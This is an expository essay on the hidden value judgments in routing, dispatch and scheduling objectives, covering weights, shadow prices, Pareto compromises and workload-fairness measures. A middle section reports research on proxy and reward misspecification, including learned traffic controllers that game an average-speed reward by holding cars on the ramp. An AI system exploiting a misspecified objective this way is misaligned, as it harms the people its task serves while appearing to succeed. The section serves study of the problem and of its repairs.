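# Value judgments hidden in the optimization objectives of logistics and routing systems

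## Routing, dispatch and scheduling as optimization problems

Organizations that move goods or people must decide, usually every day, where each vehicle goes, in what order it makes its stops and who drives it. Since the 1950s mathematicians have treated these decisions as optimization problems. Someone describes the possible plans, writes a rule that gives each plan a number, and lists the conditions a plan has to meet. A computer then searches for the plan with the best number. Fuel distributors, parcel carriers, bus operators, ambulance services and ride-hailing platforms all use planning software like this. The number usually measures miles, hours or money. But a plan also affects which customer waits longest, how long a driver works and which streets the trucks use. The number may not reflect these effects, but whoever writes the rule still takes a position on them, often without noticing.

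In an optimization problem, the *decisions* are what a planner can vary, such as the order of stops. The *objective function*, or *objective*, is the quantity to minimize or maximize, such as total driving time. A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet, such as a maximum shift length. In mathematics, "optimal" means only that a plan scores best on the objective among all the plans that meet the constraints.

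### The vehicle routing problem

Dantzig and Ramser (1959), in *The Truck Dispatching Problem*, posed the case from which the field grew. George Dantzig was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, John Ramser worked for the Atlantic Refining Company, and their subject was petrol. A terminal supplies a number of service stations, each station has ordered a known quantity, and the trucks all have the same capacity. For every pair of points there is a variable x(i,j) that equals 1 if the plan links the two and 0 if it does not. The objective is the total distance,

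D = Σ d(i,j) · x(i,j),

where d(i,j) is the distance between points i and j, and the aim is to make D as small as possible. The constraints are that every station receives its whole order in one delivery and that no truck carries more than it can hold. Researchers now call this the *vehicle routing problem*: finding the best set of routes for a fleet that must serve a given set of customers.

Trying every plan is impractical because a single truck with 15 points to visit already has 653,837,184,000 different routes. Dantzig and Ramser therefore let the variables take fractional values so that they could use known methods, then resolved the leftover fractions by trial and error. In their worked example with twelve stations, this gave a total of 294 distance units, and they believed the true minimum was 290. Nobody had yet used the method in practice.

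At the end of the paper, they returned to the full-delivery constraint. They pointed out that the trucks would drive less if the company could deliver somewhat more or less than each station ordered, and least of all if it only had to keep every station from running dry. Requiring full delivery was therefore a choice that favoured the stations and made the company's trucks drive farther.

Distance and money are still the most common objectives in the field. *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants* (Vidal, Laporte and Matl, 2019) reports that most routing studies take cost as the main objective, and that many plans minimizing only cost cannot be put into practice. It sorts the other measures planners need into seven groups: profitability in a wider sense than cost, service quality, equity (how evenly, or how fairly by some stated standard, a plan spreads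 benefits and burdens), consistency from day to day, simplicity, reliability, and externalities (effects on outsiders, such as emissions and accident risk).

### One truck, three customers, six tours

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how much depends on the objective. It comes from a disaster relief project at the University Transportation Research Center, a consortium of universities in and around New York. A truck leaves depot A with supplies for three places, B, C and D, and then returns to A. Driving in either direction takes 2 hours between A and B or A and D, 4 hours between B and D, and 8 hours between C and any of the others. The truck can visit the three places in six orders.

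| Order of visits | Driving time (hours) | B waits | C waits | D waits | Total waiting | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-A | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| A-D-C-B-A | 20 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 18 |
| A-B-D-C-A | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 | 14 |
| A-D-B-C-A | 22 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| A-C-B-D-A | 22 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| A-C-D-B-A | 22 | 20 | 8 | 16 | 44 | 20 |

A planner who minimizes driving time sends the truck to B, C and D on a 20-hour round trip, and the three places get their supplies after 2, 10 and 18 hours. If the truck goes to D before C, the trip takes two hours longer, but the supplies arrive after 2, 6 and 14 hours, and the total waiting time falls from 30 hours to 22.

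ABCD and ADCB are the same loop driven in opposite directions, and both take 20 hours. On ABCD, B waits 2 hours and D waits 18, while on ADCB the waits are reversed. An objective that counts only driving time scores the two routes equally, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. Dantzig and Ramser's formulation treats them as a single plan, because its variables record which points a truck links but not the direction of travel.

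ABDC makes C wait 14 hours for its supplies, against 10 on the shortest tour, so it is not clearly the humane choice. C would do best if the truck went there first, but then B and D would wait 16 hours or more. All six tours are *Pareto-optimal* for the three places, meaning that no switch from one to another shortens anybody's wait without lengthening somebody else's. Choosing among them on the customers' behalf therefore requires a judgment about whose hours matter more.

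The University Transportation Research Center's *Disaster Relief Routing Under Uncertainty* (2017), the final report of a project by Sung Hoon Chung and Yinglei Li, is built around five objectives: the number of vehicles, total travel time, the sum of arrival times, the sum of arrival times weighted by each place's demand, and the latest arrival. The latest arrival is a *min-max objective*, which minimizes the worst single outcome. The other four are *min-sum objectives*, which minimize a total. In the four-point problem, the plain sum of arrival times and the latest arrival both favour ABDC (or the similar ADBC). Weighting by demand can change the best route. Suppose B and D need equal amounts and C needs more. ABDC remains best until C's need reaches three times B's. Between three and eight times, the 20-hour tour is best, and beyond eight times the truck should go to C first. A relief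 agency that cares only about waiting and a haulier that cares only about fuel may therefore choose the same route, so the route alone does not reveal which objective produced it.

### Dispatch and shift scheduling

*Dispatch* means deciding, as requests arrive, which vehicle or worker takes which job. The planner does not know all the customers in advance and has little time to compute. Brown and Graves (1981), in *Real-Time Dispatch of Petroleum Tank Trucks*, described a system in daily use at the oil company Chevron, which sent out about 2,600 loads a day from more than 80 terminals on a fleet of over 300 vehicles. Almost every order filled a truck, so the program had to assign orders to trucks rather than plan rounds with several stops. Orders came in until a daily cut-off, after which the program had a fraction of a second of computer time for each terminal.

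The objective added up the cost of each trip and a penalty for every vehicle shift that ran too long or too short. Brown and Graves first tried rigid shift lengths, in line with a common belief that a good dispatch keeps all the equipment fully busy, but found that there might be no plan that met them. A fixed minimum and maximum worked better but required a lot of checking beforehand. They finally let the program break the limits at a set penalty rate, and treated the government's limits on driving hours as much less flexible than ordinary overtime. The program could now schedule a long day for a driver, which had previously been ruled out, if doing so saved more than the penalty, though on paper the change looks like a technical repair. Brown and Graves reported that the system spread work more evenly among vehicles than human dispatchers had, cut transport costs by about three percent,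 and let dispatchers override it.

In shift scheduling, the decisions are which hours each person works. The constraints usually include having enough staff at each hour and keeping within legal limits on working time, and the objective is usually to minimize labour cost. Small changes in the formula directly affect workers, who may have to start early or lose an evening.

### Where a value judgment can hide

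A *hidden value judgment* is a choice between competing interests that is built into a formula without being presented as a choice. In the four-point problem, such a judgment can enter at every stage of the work, from writing the objective to defending the result.

- The planner chooses what to count. Driving time favours a 20-hour tour and waiting favours ABDC.
- Somebody's costs count and somebody else's do not. Total waiting covers the three places but leaves out the driver, who works two hours longer on ABDC, and anyone who lives along the road.
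- Different goods need a common unit before anyone can add them, and the usual unit is money. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the conversion rates carry assumptions about how important each good is and how far more of one can make up for less of another, and that consistent sums do not turn these assumptions into the preferences of the people concerned.
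- A *weight* is the number that multiplies one goal when a planner adds several into a single objective. Leaving the weights out is a choice of weights as well: the plain sum of arrival times counts a hamlet and a town alike.
- Some goals become constraints. If nobody may wait more than 15 hours, both 20-hour tours drop out before any comparison of cost. If the limit is 18 hours, both stay in.
- The problem has to stop somewhere. Suppose the planner stops the clock at the last delivery, and the drive home no longer counts. ABDC then takes 14 hours and ABCD takes 18, so the longer tour has become the shorter one.
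- Ties need breaking. When a candidate link was only as good as one already found, Dantzig and Ramser allowed the procedure to reject it, "to eliminate arbitrariness of formal procedure", which leaves the order of the list in charge. A program that picks between ABCD and ADCB alphabetically will make D wait 18 hours every time.
- People use the word "optimal" to defend a plan, as though best on this measure meant best.

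The 20-hour tour may still be acceptable. If B, C and D are warehouses that will not open the crates until Monday, it harms no one. But the person who knows this may have had no say in the formula.

### Six problems that modellers neglect

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines value judgments in optimization generally. It follows an optimization from modelling through measurement and computing to its use, and identifies six problems along the way. It argues from real and invented cases and does not estimate how often any of the problems occurs.

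One problem is misspecified values. A model may leave out a value entirely, as when a shirt maker picks the cheapest textile supplier without considering factory conditions. It may also treat a value as a constraint when it should be an objective. A city can let private companies maximize profit as long as they serve poor neighbourhoods to an agreed level, or it can have a public agency maximize access within a budget. Both approaches include access and thrift, but their results may differ greatly because solutions tend to lie at the edge of a constraint. A company maximizing profit has no reason to provide more than the minimum service. The opposite mistake is to treat a value as an objective when it should be a constraint. Safety, for example, can't be a car maker's only objective, because the safest car would be one that never moved.

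An optimization problem can also separate decisions that should be made together. A transit authority might fix the number of carpool lanes and then set the toll to suit that number, although the toll affects how many people drive and the lanes affect how many share a car. A problem can also cover too short a time, since a decision that is best once may do harm when repeated. Laufer and colleagues cite software that directed police to neighbourhoods with a record of crime, and whose results then influenced where it sent them next.

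The third problem is treating an organization as if all its members wanted the same thing. A board may find that the best use of earnings is a dividend if it has no union members, and higher pay if it does. Models for "workforce optimization" are often built on the premise that an employer may allocate employees' time freely, so their decision variables already reflect one side's view of the relationship. This is perhaps the paper's most revealing point about shift scheduling, because few people would look for a value judgment in the decision variables.

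The fourth is mismeasurement. A delivery company may assume constant fuel use per mile, which is merely imprecise, but other errors are biased in one direction. A risk score that helped allocate health services for about 200 million Americans a year predicted future costs instead of needs, and because Black patients had less access to care, it recommended fewer of them for extra help. The fifth is faulty solution steps, where someone simplifies a problem or solves it approximately without reporting how far off the answer may be. Dantzig and Ramser did report this, with their 294 and 290, as did Brown and Graves, who checked their quick method against a known bound and found it within half a percent.

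The last problem is the use of "optimal" as a justification. Laufer and colleagues point out that switching between "minimize" and "maximize" in any problem makes the worst plan the optimal one. By narrowing the options and framing the objective to suit, one can make any decision the optimum of some problem, including a decision already made.

The six differ in kind. A modeller would want to correct a faulty approximation or a noisy measurement whatever her values, but better engineering cannot settle the choice between maximizing profit and maximizing access. The health score falls in between, because predicting cost suits an insurer but cost is a poor measure of need. Tie-breaking is not a separate item among the six, but it may matter every day in routing, where a loop and its reverse often have the same objective value.

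### Putting the outsiders back in

Two years later, Helen Nissenbaum worked with other co-authors on how to correct the bad results of optimization. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) object to the habit of calling every bad result an "unintended consequence", because the phrase leaves out who suffered and what went wrong. Their six-step method is to (1) start from the plain optimization, (2) find everyone it affects and sort the effects into costs and benefits, (3) name the bad practice responsible, (4) choose how to quantify the effect, (5) look for feedback over time, and (6) decide at which level to make the correction. The bad practices are ignorance, error and a preoccupation with immediate interests. The levels run from direct operations, through rules and monitoring, up to long-term strategy.

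The paper's main example is in effect a small shift schedule. A company wants to cut the time its staff lose at the water cooler, so it assigns each employee to one of several time slots, with a cap on the number in each. The employees count as outsiders to this problem, even though they work there, because the objective leaves out their goals. Separate slots keep employees from meeting, so the company may lose trust, ideas and eventually staff. The fix adds a term to the objective for every pair of employees, with a benefit if they share a slot and a penalty if they do not.

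This goes further than Laufer and colleagues in one respect, because it gives a modeller something to do on finding that the formula has left a person out. But the original viewpoint can easily survive the repair. In the example, Nokhiz and colleagues define the benefit of a meeting by its contribution to productivity, so the employees' wish for company counts only as far as it benefits the employer. Each new term also needs a weight. If waiting time is added to driving time in the four-point problem, the 22-hour tour wins once an hour of waiting counts for more than a quarter of an hour of driving, and someone still has to decide whether it does. Nokhiz and colleagues accept this. They ask how to trade an hour's delay in building a road against the displacement of a household, and answer that their framework is meant to expose such conflicts, not resolve them. They also concede that finding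 all the people affected remains difficult.

### The objection from the firm's own costs

A haulier might object that a firm makes no claim about justice when it minimizes its own costs. Its software only computes the route to take if the goal is to drive the fewest miles. The formula leaves things out, but so does every model, since a model that included everything would be as hard to use as the world itself. If omission is enough to make a hidden value judgment, then every calculation contains one, and the charge is no stronger against routing software than against any other calculation.

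Useful models do have to drop information, as Laufer and colleagues accept, and they deny that this is always a problem. They object to neglect, by which they mean a failure to care for something properly, and omissions differ greatly in how neglectful they are. Omitting the truck's colour from the four-point problem affects nobody, but omitting the arrival times may leave D waiting 16 hours longer than on an equally cheap tour. Of all the things a model omits, only a much smaller set needs defending, namely those whose inclusion would change the plan and shift a burden from one person to another.

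The point about the firm stops holding once the truck leaves the depot, because the consequences then fall on people who never adopted the "if". Laufer and colleagues compare them to people downstream of a polluting factory, who may have no contract with it and may not know that it affects them. In some markets, a customer who dislikes waiting can go elsewhere, which gives the firm its own reason to count the wait. The objection is strongest in those markets and much weaker for a village after an earthquake, residents on a truck route, or a driver with no other job on offer.

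Firms do not behave as though they care only about cost. Brown and Graves list fair workloads, safety standards and customer service alongside transport cost among the aims of the Chevron system, and the plans that Vidal and colleagues call impossible to apply are those that minimized only cost. Companies make trade-offs among such aims whether or not anyone writes the trade-offs down. Laufer and colleagues add that when an aim is missing from the formula, a reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether the omission was careless or deliberate. Finding out requires learning what the people who wrote the formula knew.

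## Mathematical analysis of weights, constraints and priority orders

A formula fixes how much of one goal the software trades for another, and anyone with the formula and the data can calculate that rate, though the formula may not show why its author left something out. Vidal and colleagues report that routing models include goals other than cost through a weighted sum, a hierarchy or a constraint. All three set a rate of exchange, but it is explicit only in the weighted sum.

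### Weights as prices

Suppose a dispatcher has two plans for the same day. Plan P drives 100 miles and delivers 40 minutes late in total. Plan Q drives 112 miles and is 10 minutes late. The objective is

a · (miles) + b · (minutes late),

and the software picks the lower score. Q wins when 112a + 10b is less than 100a + 40b, which happens when b/a is above 0.4. The ratio b/a is the price of a minute's lateness in miles. At 0.5, the software will drive up to half a mile farther to save one minute, and no more. Doubling both weights changes nothing.

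The trade-off depends on the units as well as the weights. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 and someone changes the lateness data from minutes to hours without adjusting the weights, the same delay counts one-sixtieth as much and the software switches from Q to P.

Adding up minutes of lateness treats one customer's hour-long delay as equal to one-minute delays for sixty customers. If the planner squares each customer's lateness first, the single late customer scores 3,600 and the sixty score 60 in total. Disaster relief researchers similarly use "deprivation costs", which rise faster the longer someone goes without supplies.

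### Constraints and shadow prices

A constraint rules out any result that falls short of a required level but gives no credit for exceeding it, which is why the profit-maximizing transport company in the work of Laufer and colleagues had no reason to exceed the agreed service. Many delivery contractors, for instance, agree to a minimum share of on-time deliveries. If that share is 95 percent, the other 5 percent can be late without penalty, and the objective is the same whether they are an hour late or a day late. Cost-minimizing software will tend to use up that allowance, probably on the customers who are most expensive to reach.

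The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the best achievable objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. Take a firm with 100 hours of delivery work a day. Ten employed drivers cost $20 an hour and may each work up to H hours. A subcontractor does the rest at $32 an hour. For any H up to 10, the lowest daily cost is

C(H) = 20 · 10H + 32 · (100 − 10H) = 3,200 − 120H.

The cost is $2,240 with an eight-hour cap and $2,120 with a nine-hour cap. The shadow price is therefore $120 per hour added to the cap, or $12 per driver-hour, which is the difference between the two rates of pay. With a ten-hour cap the drivers can do all the work, so loosening the cap further saves nothing and the shadow price is zero.

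With the cap at eight, every driver works exactly eight hours. The software would not shorten anyone's shift to seven hours even if the subcontractor charged only a cent an hour more than the drivers, and it would not schedule a ninth hour even if the subcontractor charged $500. The shadow price of the cap depends on the subcontractor's rate. If that rate rises to $50, the cap costs the firm $30 for each additional driver hour it prevents.

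The firm could instead drop the cap and add a penalty to the objective for each hour beyond eight. With a $15 penalty, everyone works eight hours while the subcontractor charges $32, but all ten drivers work ten hours when the rate rises to $50. The penalty fixes the price of an extra hour and lets the hours vary, whereas a cap does the reverse. Brown and Graves replaced rigid shift lengths with penalties at Chevron, which moved the risk of a busy market from the company to the drivers.

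Routes are discrete, so their shadow prices jump. In the four-point problem of the previous section, suppose the planner minimizes driving time under a limit on the longest wait. Tightening the limit from 24 hours to 18 adds no driving, because the 20-hour tour still meets it. Tightening it by one more minute adds two hours of driving, but the limit can then fall to 14 hours with no further increase. No tour meets a limit below 14 hours. A planner who tests only small changes may conclude that shorter waits require no extra driving or a great deal of it, depending on the limit she starts from.

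### Priority orders

Under a strict priority order, the software compares plans on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. This amounts to a weighted sum in which the top goal's weight exceeds any difference the next goal could make.

The best-known case in routing concerns time windows, the periods in which each customer will accept a delivery. Researchers have long compared their methods on a set of test problems that Marius Solomon published in 1987. Approximate methods usually rank plans by the number of vehicles and then by distance, while exact methods generally minimize distance alone. On RC101, one of Solomon's problems with 100 customers, the vehicles-first ranking puts a plan with 14 vehicles and a distance of about 1,697 units ahead of the distance-minimizing plan, which has 15 vehicles and a distance of about 1,620.

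The convention thus ranks the solution with one fewer vehicle higher despite 77 extra units of driving, and would still do so if the increase were 770 units. One of the fifteen drivers has no route, and the average route grows from 108 units to 121. A unit of distance is also a unit of travel time in these problems, so the remaining fourteen drive about 12 percent longer on average. Neither version counts the time drivers spend parked, waiting for a customer's time window to open.

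The convention has a sensible rationale, since a vehicle and its driver usually cost far more than a few extra miles. But many models include a fixed cost per route, which accounts for this with a finite value. Here, a fixed cost above 77 units would favour 14 vehicles, and a lower one would favour 15. Having to enter a number at least lets the planner question whether it is right.

### Compromises that no weights select

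Suppose three routes could serve two villages, with waits of (1, 10), (10, 1) or (6, 6) hours. All three are Pareto-optimal. Many people would choose (6, 6), but minimizing a weighted sum of the waits never selects it. With weights v and w, (6, 6) scores 6(v + w). The other two score v + 10w and 10v + w, which average 5.5(v + w), so at least one of them always scores lower. As the planner shifts weight from one village to the other, the software switches directly from one village's best route to the other's.

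*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for problems with several goals, uses the standard term *unsupported* for such outcomes. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), there are none if the outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set, in which a straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Each Pareto-optimal outcome can then be reached with some set of weights. Routes are separate points with gaps between them, so they have no such guarantee. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) names the travelling salesman problem, which is routing with a single vehicle, as a case where weighted sums may work poorly. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that weights find only the extremes when the Pareto-optimal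 outcomes curve toward the worse outcomes throughout.

This matters less when the route repeats. If the truck goes out daily, the planner can alternate between (1, 10) and (10, 1), and each village then waits 5.5 hours on average, which is better for both than (6, 6). After an earthquake there may be only one trip, so the planner cannot alternate, and the formula cannot choose the compromise (6, 6) either.

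A different objective can choose the (6, 6) route. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses the weighted Chebyshev objective, which minimizes the largest weighted cost and can reach the whole Pareto set. With equal weights, the three routes score 10, 10 and 6, so this objective selects (6, 6). A constraint that no village may wait more than seven hours also selects it.

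*The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient method for minimization problems that still approximates the full range of good outcomes using weighted sums alone. The example shows why this is possible. With equal weights, the chosen plan's total wait cannot exceed the 12 hours of (6, 6), so neither village can wait more than 12 hours, twice its wait under the compromise. This bound is useful to a planner who wants a rough picture of the options, but it still allows one village to wait ten hours.

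### Goals left out of the objective

A goal missing from the objective has a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what can follow from such an omission. They describe the world by a list of attributes that compete for limited shared resources, each with a lowest possible value. Both the true value of a state to people and the resources it uses are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A machine maximizes a *proxy*, an objective that includes some of the attributes and omits at least one.

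If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute, such as quiet streets, were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this is harmful overall. Suppose that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, whatever search method the machine uses. In their example of a content recommender, where the proxy includes two of four attributes, true value first rises and then falls.

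Much of this carries over to routing, but the assumptions need care because attributes don't always compete at the start. Software that cuts wasted miles from a badly planned schedule may cut fuel, emissions and driving hours together. The theorem describes only the end point of that process.

The philosopher Neth raises two further objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The first is that the harm depends on how far the omitted goods can fall. The second is that the theorem's condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, though a proxy can clearly do damage even then. In his example with two goods, x and y, true value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from (3, 3), this lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. Starting from (2, 2), it raises true value slightly, from 4 to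 4.25, because y had only 2 to lose.

The first of these objections suggests where to look for harm in a routing system. Legal limits on driving hours guarantee drivers some rest, so an objective that ignores rest will push them only as far as the legal limit. Often no such limit applies to noise on a side street, so an objective that ignores noise can keep increasing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Or a person could regularly revise the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. The second remedy works in their model if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

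An objective that includes every attribute people care about can still lead to bad outcomes if it weights them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include all these attributes but trade them off at different rates than people do, as when people value 2a + b and the machine maximizes a + 2b. They prove that some such proxy leads to a bad outcome whenever one of the Pareto-optimal outcomes is bad by people's own standards. In their example, a restaurant's software optimizes for both meals served and customer satisfaction, but at some rates it sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove that harmful rates exist but do not estimate how often anyone would choose them.

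### Cars held on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on nine faulty objectives across four simulated tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what earns a high score. In one traffic task, the program controlled a few self-driving cars joining a highway among simulated human drivers. The true goal was a short average commute, but the faulty objective rewarded high average speed.

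Smaller models let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. As the models grew, their behavior changed suddenly, and the larger ones held the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but average commute time also rose because the cars on the ramp never arrived.

Five of the nine faulty objectives lowered the true score as models became larger. These were one of the four that only had the wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong thing, and the only one that measured too small an area. Another objective with the wrong weights, in an Atari game, did harm when training ran longer. Nine cases are too few for a general rate, but they suggest that a somewhat wrong weight is often tolerable and that replacing commute time with speed is a bigger mistake than it looks.

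Later work has made the ramp problem much easier to solve. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) noted that higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as cars drive the way people usually do, but that this link breaks when the program drives in ways people almost never do. They therefore penalized the program for reaching situations that are rare in ordinary driving. The loss in commute time (in thousands, lower is better) was 2.28 when the self-driving cars followed a standard model of human driving, 57.38 when the program maximized speed freely, and 1.15 with the best version of the penalty. Training directly on the true goal gave 0.93. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) kept the faulty objective and learned a correction from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. On the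 same family of tasks, this needed far fewer choices than learning an objective from scratch.

Both repairs take a "true" goal as given, and in the traffic task that goal is itself a min-sum objective, so it would also justify a long wait on the ramp if enough other drivers gained. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a plain-language goal for traffic control that explicitly allows one car to slow down if that lets ten others keep their speed, but forbids leaving cars stuck. A driver on the ramp can dispute that sentence more easily than a line of code that rewards average speed.

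A bad objective is more dangerous when the system pursuing it can find extreme plans. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, and that limiting its capability by the right amount gives good results. Their subject is highly advanced AI, whereas a program that can only reorder a truck's stops has few extreme plans to find, which gives some protection.

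### Official prices for time and life

Governments have to state some of these rates openly when they appraise roads and safety rules. In its 2016 guidance, the US Department of Transportation used 2015 dollars to value an hour of local personal travel at $13.60 (half the median household's hourly income) and an hour of business travel at $25.40. It set the *value of a statistical life* at $9.6 million, a figure based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If a million people would each pay $9.60 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, they would together pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death. The department has since raised the figure to $13.7 million for analyses with a 2024 base year.

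At the 2015 prices, one statistical life is worth about 706,000 hours of personal travel. On those prices alone, a change that saves six minutes per trip would justify one additional expected death if it affected eight million trips, but not if it affected six million.

People disagree about whether such prices should vary with income. People with less money will generally pay less to save an hour or avoid a risk. The department uses one value of a statistical life for the whole population and one value of personal time for local trips, but it sets higher values of time for passengers on planes and high-speed trains, who tend to be richer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2004 that the value of a statistical life should be allowed to differ between groups, because a uniform figure can force poor people to buy more safety than they want when they bear the cost of a rule. Critics usually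 reply that willingness to pay reflects how much money people have as well as how much they value their lives.

Sunstein's argument is weaker for most routing decisions because it depends on who pays. Residents along a truck route don't pay for the truck's journey, so putting a lower price on their safety would save them nothing and would send more trucks down poorer streets. The argument is stronger when customers buy the service themselves. Vidal and colleagues mention ride services that set different quality targets for business, standard and budget customers, which in effect sets a price of time that varies with the fare.

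### Prices that nobody endorsed

A shadow price reveals a person's values only if that person knew the alternatives and was free to choose among them. Suppose a manager caps drivers' shifts at eight hours because the law or the union requires it, and the cap implies that a ninth hour is worth $12. That figure comes from a subcontractor's price list, and the same cap would imply $30 if the subcontractor raised its rate, so it does not show what she believes the hour is worth.

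But the price also describes what the plan does, regardless of what anyone believes. With the cap in place, the firm gives up $12 for each hour it spares a driver, and the drivers bear the result, whether or not anyone has calculated the figure. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about trade-offs in general.

Working out the price lets the manager accept it or change the formula. Suppose she runs two depots with eight-hour caps, and an hour of rest for a driver costs the firm $12 at one and $30 at the other. The firm could save $18 per pair of drivers, with total rest unchanged, by sending one home after seven hours at the first depot and keeping one for nine at the second. But the drivers who work longer would not be the ones who go home early, and she cannot tell from the two prices whether that is fair.

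## Mathematical analysis of fairness measures

To judge whether work is spread fairly among drivers, a manager needs a measure of the spread, which routing software can then minimize, cap or trade off against miles. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2016) surveyed studies that do this and found that modellers often chose their measure ad hoc, with little discussion of how it would affect the routes. The choice can change the routes a great deal, and several standard measures can give a plan a better score for making every driver's day longer.

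### Six measures

The six common measures all start from a list of workloads, one per driver. The table shows their scores for three ways of dividing 50 hours of work among four drivers. Lower scores count as fairer.

| Measure | Calculation | 20, 15, 10, 5 | 20, 10, 10, 10 | 19, 19, 11, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Largest workload | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Lexicographic min-max | Compare the largest workloads, then the second largest if those tie, and so on | third | second | first |
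| Range | Largest minus smallest | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from the mean | 5 | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 5.59 | 4.33 | 7.40 |
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two drivers, over all n² ordered pairs, divided by twice the mean | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The range, the two deviations and the Gini coefficient all favour workloads of 20, 10, 10 and 10 hours. Min-max and its lexicographic extension favour 19, 19, 11 and 1 because the longest workload is an hour shorter, even though one driver gets only an hour's work. Min-max also scores the first two plans equally, although the second is more even. Most routing studies with a fairness goal use either min-max or the range.

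Matl and colleagues connect min-max with the philosopher John Rawls. The argument is that someone who had to choose a plan before knowing which driver she would be would pick the plan that is best for the worst-off driver. The economist John Harsanyi started from nearly the same thought experiment but concluded that she would pick the plan with the best average, which in routing means a min-sum objective. A planner who chooses between the two objectives is therefore also choosing between Rawls's view and Harsanyi's.

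### The axioms and what they assume

Economists compare measures of income inequality by the *axioms* they satisfy, which are conditions that a reasonable measure ought to meet. Some axioms, such as transitivity, are uncontroversial, but others depend on a particular view of fairness.

The *transfer principle*, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, concerns moving work from a busier driver to a less busy one, in an amount smaller than the difference between their workloads. The weak version requires that such a transfer not worsen the fairness score, and the strong version requires that it improve the score. The range meets only the weak version. If the 15-hour driver in the first plan hands an hour to the 10-hour driver, the range stays at 15. The mean absolute deviation also meets only the weak version, because it doesn't change when work moves between two drivers on the same side of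 the mean. Lexicographic min-max, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient meet the strong version.

A fairness measure is *scale invariant* if its score stays the same when every workload is multiplied by the same number, and *translation invariant* if its score stays the same when every workload grows by the same amount. Matl and colleagues remark that both properties reflect value judgments. For example, if two drivers work 4 and 6 hours a day, doubling their days to 8 and 12 hours leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.1 but raises the range from 2 to 4 hours. Adding four hours to each day instead, for days of 8 and 10 hours, leaves the range at 2 but lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.056. A firm that reports the Gini coefficient can therefore improve its score by adding an hour to every shift. Choosing between the two measures means deciding whether unfairness depends on the proportional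 difference between workloads or on the difference in hours.

*Anonymity* requires that the score not depend on who has which workload. This is reasonable when drivers are interchangeable, but not for a part-timer, who would get a full-time route under perfect equality. A planner can instead set a target for each person and measure deviations from it, but setting the targets then requires a value judgment. Nearly all the routing studies in the survey assume anonymity.

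*Monotonicity* matters most for routing. It requires that the score not improve when some workloads rise and none falls. Min-max satisfies it weakly, lexicographic min-max satisfies it strongly, and the other four measures do not satisfy it.

No fairness measure can satisfy both monotonicity and *inequality relevance*. Monotonicity requires that a plan's score never improve when some workloads rise and none fall. Inequality relevance requires a score of zero when all workloads are equal and a positive score otherwise, where lower scores are better. Suppose a planner lengthens the shorter routes in an unequal plan until they all match the longest. No workload has fallen, so monotonicity forbids a better score, but inequality relevance requires the score to drop to zero. A planner therefore has to give up either a score that recognizes perfect equality or the guarantee that extra work never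 counts as an improvement.

### Longer routes for everyone

Matl and colleagues worked through many small routing problems, and instance 30 shows what can happen when that guarantee is lost. Five vehicles serve 14 customers, and the software looks for plans that are Pareto-optimal for total distance and a fairness measure.

| Plan | Lengths of the five routes | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest total | 97.15, 78.04, 68.96, 53.13, 43.17 | 340.45 | 53.98 |
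| Next on the list | 83.04, 78.04, 68.96, 68.61, 43.17 | 341.83 | 39.87 |
| Smallest maximum | 75.48, 74.67, 74.60, 72.80, 72.21 | 369.76 | 3.27 |
| Smallest range | 81.90, 81.75, 81.45, 81.32, 81.28 | 407.69 | 0.62 |

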